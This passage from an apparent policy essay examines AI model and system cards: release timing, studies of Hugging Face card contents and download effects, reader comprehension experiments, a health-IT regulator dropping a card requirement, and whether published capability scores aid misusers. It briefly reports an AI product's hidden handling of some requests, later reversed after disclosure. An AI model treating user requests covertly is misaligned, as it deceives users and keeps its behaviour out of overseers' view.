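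Such a rule can hide evidence relevant to the disagreement over acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by normal progress. The unreleased models made that interpretation hard to maintain.

The other complaint is that launch dates rush the tests. Anthropic published at least four system cards between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and a laboratory trial like the one on novices and viruses takes eight weeks, most of that period. Small errors suggest some haste. The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its summary of an outside group's findings. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, it corrected several figures labelled with the wrong model's name. None of these errors affected a safety conclusion,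 and Anthropic listed the corrections, which is better practice than changing the file silently. But if wrong labels and quotations can reach publication, an error in the analysis could too.

There are still good reasons to publish a card with each release. A release is public, so people notice when the card is missing, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Outsiders don't see when a company's staff start using a new model. The company also wants to sell the product, which gives it a reason to finish the card by launch, whereas a periodic report can be a month late without any customer complaining. The dangers of public misuse begin at release and depend on that version's safeguards, which a report on all of a company's models may cover only briefly.

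The two kinds of disclosure address different risks, so a developer can do both. Anthropic already publishes model cards with its releases and publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. It sometimes omits the slowest tests for models that do not advance the frontier. California's law also requires a public report for each release and regular summaries of risk from internal use, but the summaries go to a state office, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

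METR used the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders cannot see that date. If developers published it, a law could require a short risk report within, say, 60 days, and anyone could tell when a company was late. Competitors would learn something about the company's pace from the date, but much less than they would from the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

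## Studies of whether model cards change what readers do

An accurate card prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Most research on whether people do concerns the short cards that accompany open-weight models, because researchers can collect thousands of them and see how often each model is downloaded. These findings apply only indirectly to frontier developers' system cards, which are far longer and often describe models that nobody outside the company can download.

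### What developers write on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Developers had written cards for 32,111 of them (43%), and these models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify which of the usual headings each developer had filled in.

| Heading | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
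| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

More than four in five cards had nothing on the model's limitations, and a similar share had no test results. Among the cards with a section on uses, only 8.1% mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses, compared with 44.6% for the most downloaded models. Developers may leave these parts out because they are hard to write. In Hugging Face's own user research, the sections on limitations and uses were the most difficult.

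*Responsible AI in the OSS*, a later study by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, suggests that even these figures were too high. It covered 456,545 usable models on the platform in June 2024 and ignored placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts automatically. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of the models and risks or limitations for 2.2%. The equivalent figure for limitations in 2022, counting models without cards, was about 7.5%. Chakraborti and colleagues link the gap to the placeholders, although the platform had also grown a great deal since 2022.

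They then studied 789 language models that had competed on a public leaderboard. Developers of higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks, with 53% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. Companies were also less likely to document risks than otherwise similar developers. These estimates are rough because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, and in a larger sample of about 7,100 models, companies did not clearly differ from other developers. Still, developers competing on performance have an obvious reason not to document risks.

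*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it covers included evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% named out-of-scope uses. But a sample of 100 cards, chosen to span different kinds of model, is weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of others.

### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they added detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control, they tracked 92 similar models whose cards stayed missing or sparse.

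| | First batch (26 models) | Second batch (16 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in downloads with a new card | +2.2% | +29.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.5% to +5.9% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Change in the control group | +2.4% | Not significant |

The abstract describes this as a moderate increase in downloads. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, but nearly all of the increase came from the second batch. That batch had only 16 models, so one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase.

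The experiment is weak evidence that a detailed card attracts more users, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control models too.

A 29% increase in downloads, even if well established, would not show that cards reduce harm. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and 50 of them (5%) use it for something it does badly, such as diagnosing patients. If a new card raises downloads to 1,290 and the share stays the same, about 65 people will use it that way. The card would have to cut the share to 3.9% to bring the number back to 50. A card with an effective warning might lower downloads, because some people would read it and realise that they need a different model.

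The extra users may also come for reasons unrelated to risk. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that a card's length, code examples and links were among the features associated with a model's popularity on Hugging Face. Of 18 popular cards examined closely, 17 contained code that readers could copy, while 12 covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. These are correlations, and developers of popular models may put more work into their cards. But if instructions attract people, a card with no warnings would increase downloads just as much.

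### What readers understand and choose

Readers have to understand a card before they can act on it. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts first explored a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did, and one thought the dataset named in the card was the model.

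The researchers then demonstrated their own interactive card, which had plainer language, warnings and a box where readers could test sentences. Eighteen of the 20 participants found it easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. These answers are encouraging, but everyone saw the standard card first, so they had some practice before they reached the new one. People may also be polite about a prototype when its designers are asking the questions.

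Neither card helped much with risks. Only four analysts thought that the interactive card's ethically difficult examples could start a discussion. Another analyst asked about the section on unintended uses, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" A warning that states how often the model fails at a specific task would be easier to act on than a general statement about bias.

A shorter document can help people make a case. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. Participants worked from either a full impact assessment report or a short card listing the system's benefits, risks and safeguards. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Every participant had one of the two documents, so the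 study cannot show how much either one helps compared with having none. The quality of an email also does not show whether its recommendation was right.

None of these participants had to choose between models. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 British employees to pick one of two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. About half the participants, selected at random, also saw energy ratings, a poor F for the five-star model and a good B for the three-star one. The ratings raised the share who chose the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%.

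This is strong evidence that a disclosed fact can change which model people choose, at least when it appears as a single letter on the screen where they choose. However, the stakes were low, and finding a limitation on page 180 of a system card is much harder. The experiment also showed that people can be misled by inaccurate ratings, since both models were really GPT-4o mini and the difference the ratings described did not exist.

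Readers may also give the most weight to the wrong facts. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports two survey experiments on labels for an AI device in cardiology. Patients were more willing to use the device if the label mentioned oversight by their care provider, regulatory approval, high performance or a clear benefit over care without AI. They cared less about whether the developer had validated the device externally or internally. Yet a performance figure is much more credible if someone has checked it outside the setting where the device was developed.

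Researchers could test model cards directly by giving software buyers a real task and several models, one of which is known to fail at it. They could randomly give each buyer no card, an accurate one-page card or an accurate full system card, and count how many in each group chose the unsuitable model. They should also count how many rejected a suitable model, since a long list of risks could scare buyers away from all the models.

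### When a few expert readers are enough

A model card can be useful even if few people read it. If one specialist finds a problem in it and persuades the developer to fix the model, every user benefits, including those who never knew the card existed. This route suits the long system cards of frontier developers better than the first one. For it to work, the card has to include the problem, someone has to recognise that the problem matters, and that person needs enough influence to make the developer respond.

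The best evidence for this kind of pressure comes from outside audits. Crisan and colleagues cite research in which public audits reduced bias in the targeted companies' products, compared with those of other companies. But outsiders decide what to test and publish in an audit, whereas a developer writes its own model card and can leave out the most damaging result.

Anthropic's quick reversal over its hidden handling of some Fable 5 requests roughly illustrates how the process works for frontier models. Disclosure clearly led Anthropic to change the product, but crediting the system card in particular would require showing that critics learned of the plan there and not from another launch document.

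The Mythos Preview card may also have helped change government policy. The June executive order and the request to limit GPT-5.6 both came within three months of its publication. This timing is consistent with disclosure prompting regulators to act, but Anthropic's announcement and the press had spread the same message, so the card's own contribution is unclear.

In American healthcare, a regulator abolished a requirement for model cards. The requirement came from a rule finalised in late 2023, which made developers of certified health-record software disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). These facts included the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks and external validation, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026), which compared the "AI model cards" to nutrition labels.

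In January 2026 the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed removing the model card requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule in October eliminated the requirement.

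The agency had a point about the evidence, since none of the studies above shows that a card improved anyone's care. But the requirement had been in effect for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop it, so researchers had little time to find a benefit. They could still search hospitals' purchasing records from 2025 and 2026 for tools that were rejected because of their cards, which would be the kind of evidence the agency found lacking.

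### Cards as advertising

If a card attracts customers, developers have an incentive to write it partly as an advertisement. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 sets of guidelines on AI and ethics with ten model cards and three earlier surveys of cards. It found that developers mostly wrote about their models' capabilities and reliability, and neglected fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that research has found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what models achieve in independent use. Even alarming results can be good publicity for a frontier model, which was Sam Altman's complaint about the promotion of Mythos.

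The commercial benefit of model cards gives developers a motive to publish them even where no law requires it, so it is not a reason to stop. A card that helps sales can also contain bad news, as Anthropic's do. The objection that cards are advertising is better understood as an argument for outside checks and compulsory headings, because developers who have to report where a model fails can't fill the whole card with its strengths.

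A more serious worry is that a card may help criminals choose a model, since they could look for high scores on writing exploits or answering virology questions. How much this matters depends on who can use the model. Few attackers could act on the Mythos Preview card, but if an open-weight model's card reported the same score, they could download the model that day.

Determined misusers can compare models themselves, so leaving out the score would mainly hinder casual ones, and it would also keep defenders uninformed. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the score while withholding the prompts and methods that produced the dangerous answers. If publishing even the score alone seems too dangerous, the developer should reconsider offering the model for download before deciding to withhold the score.
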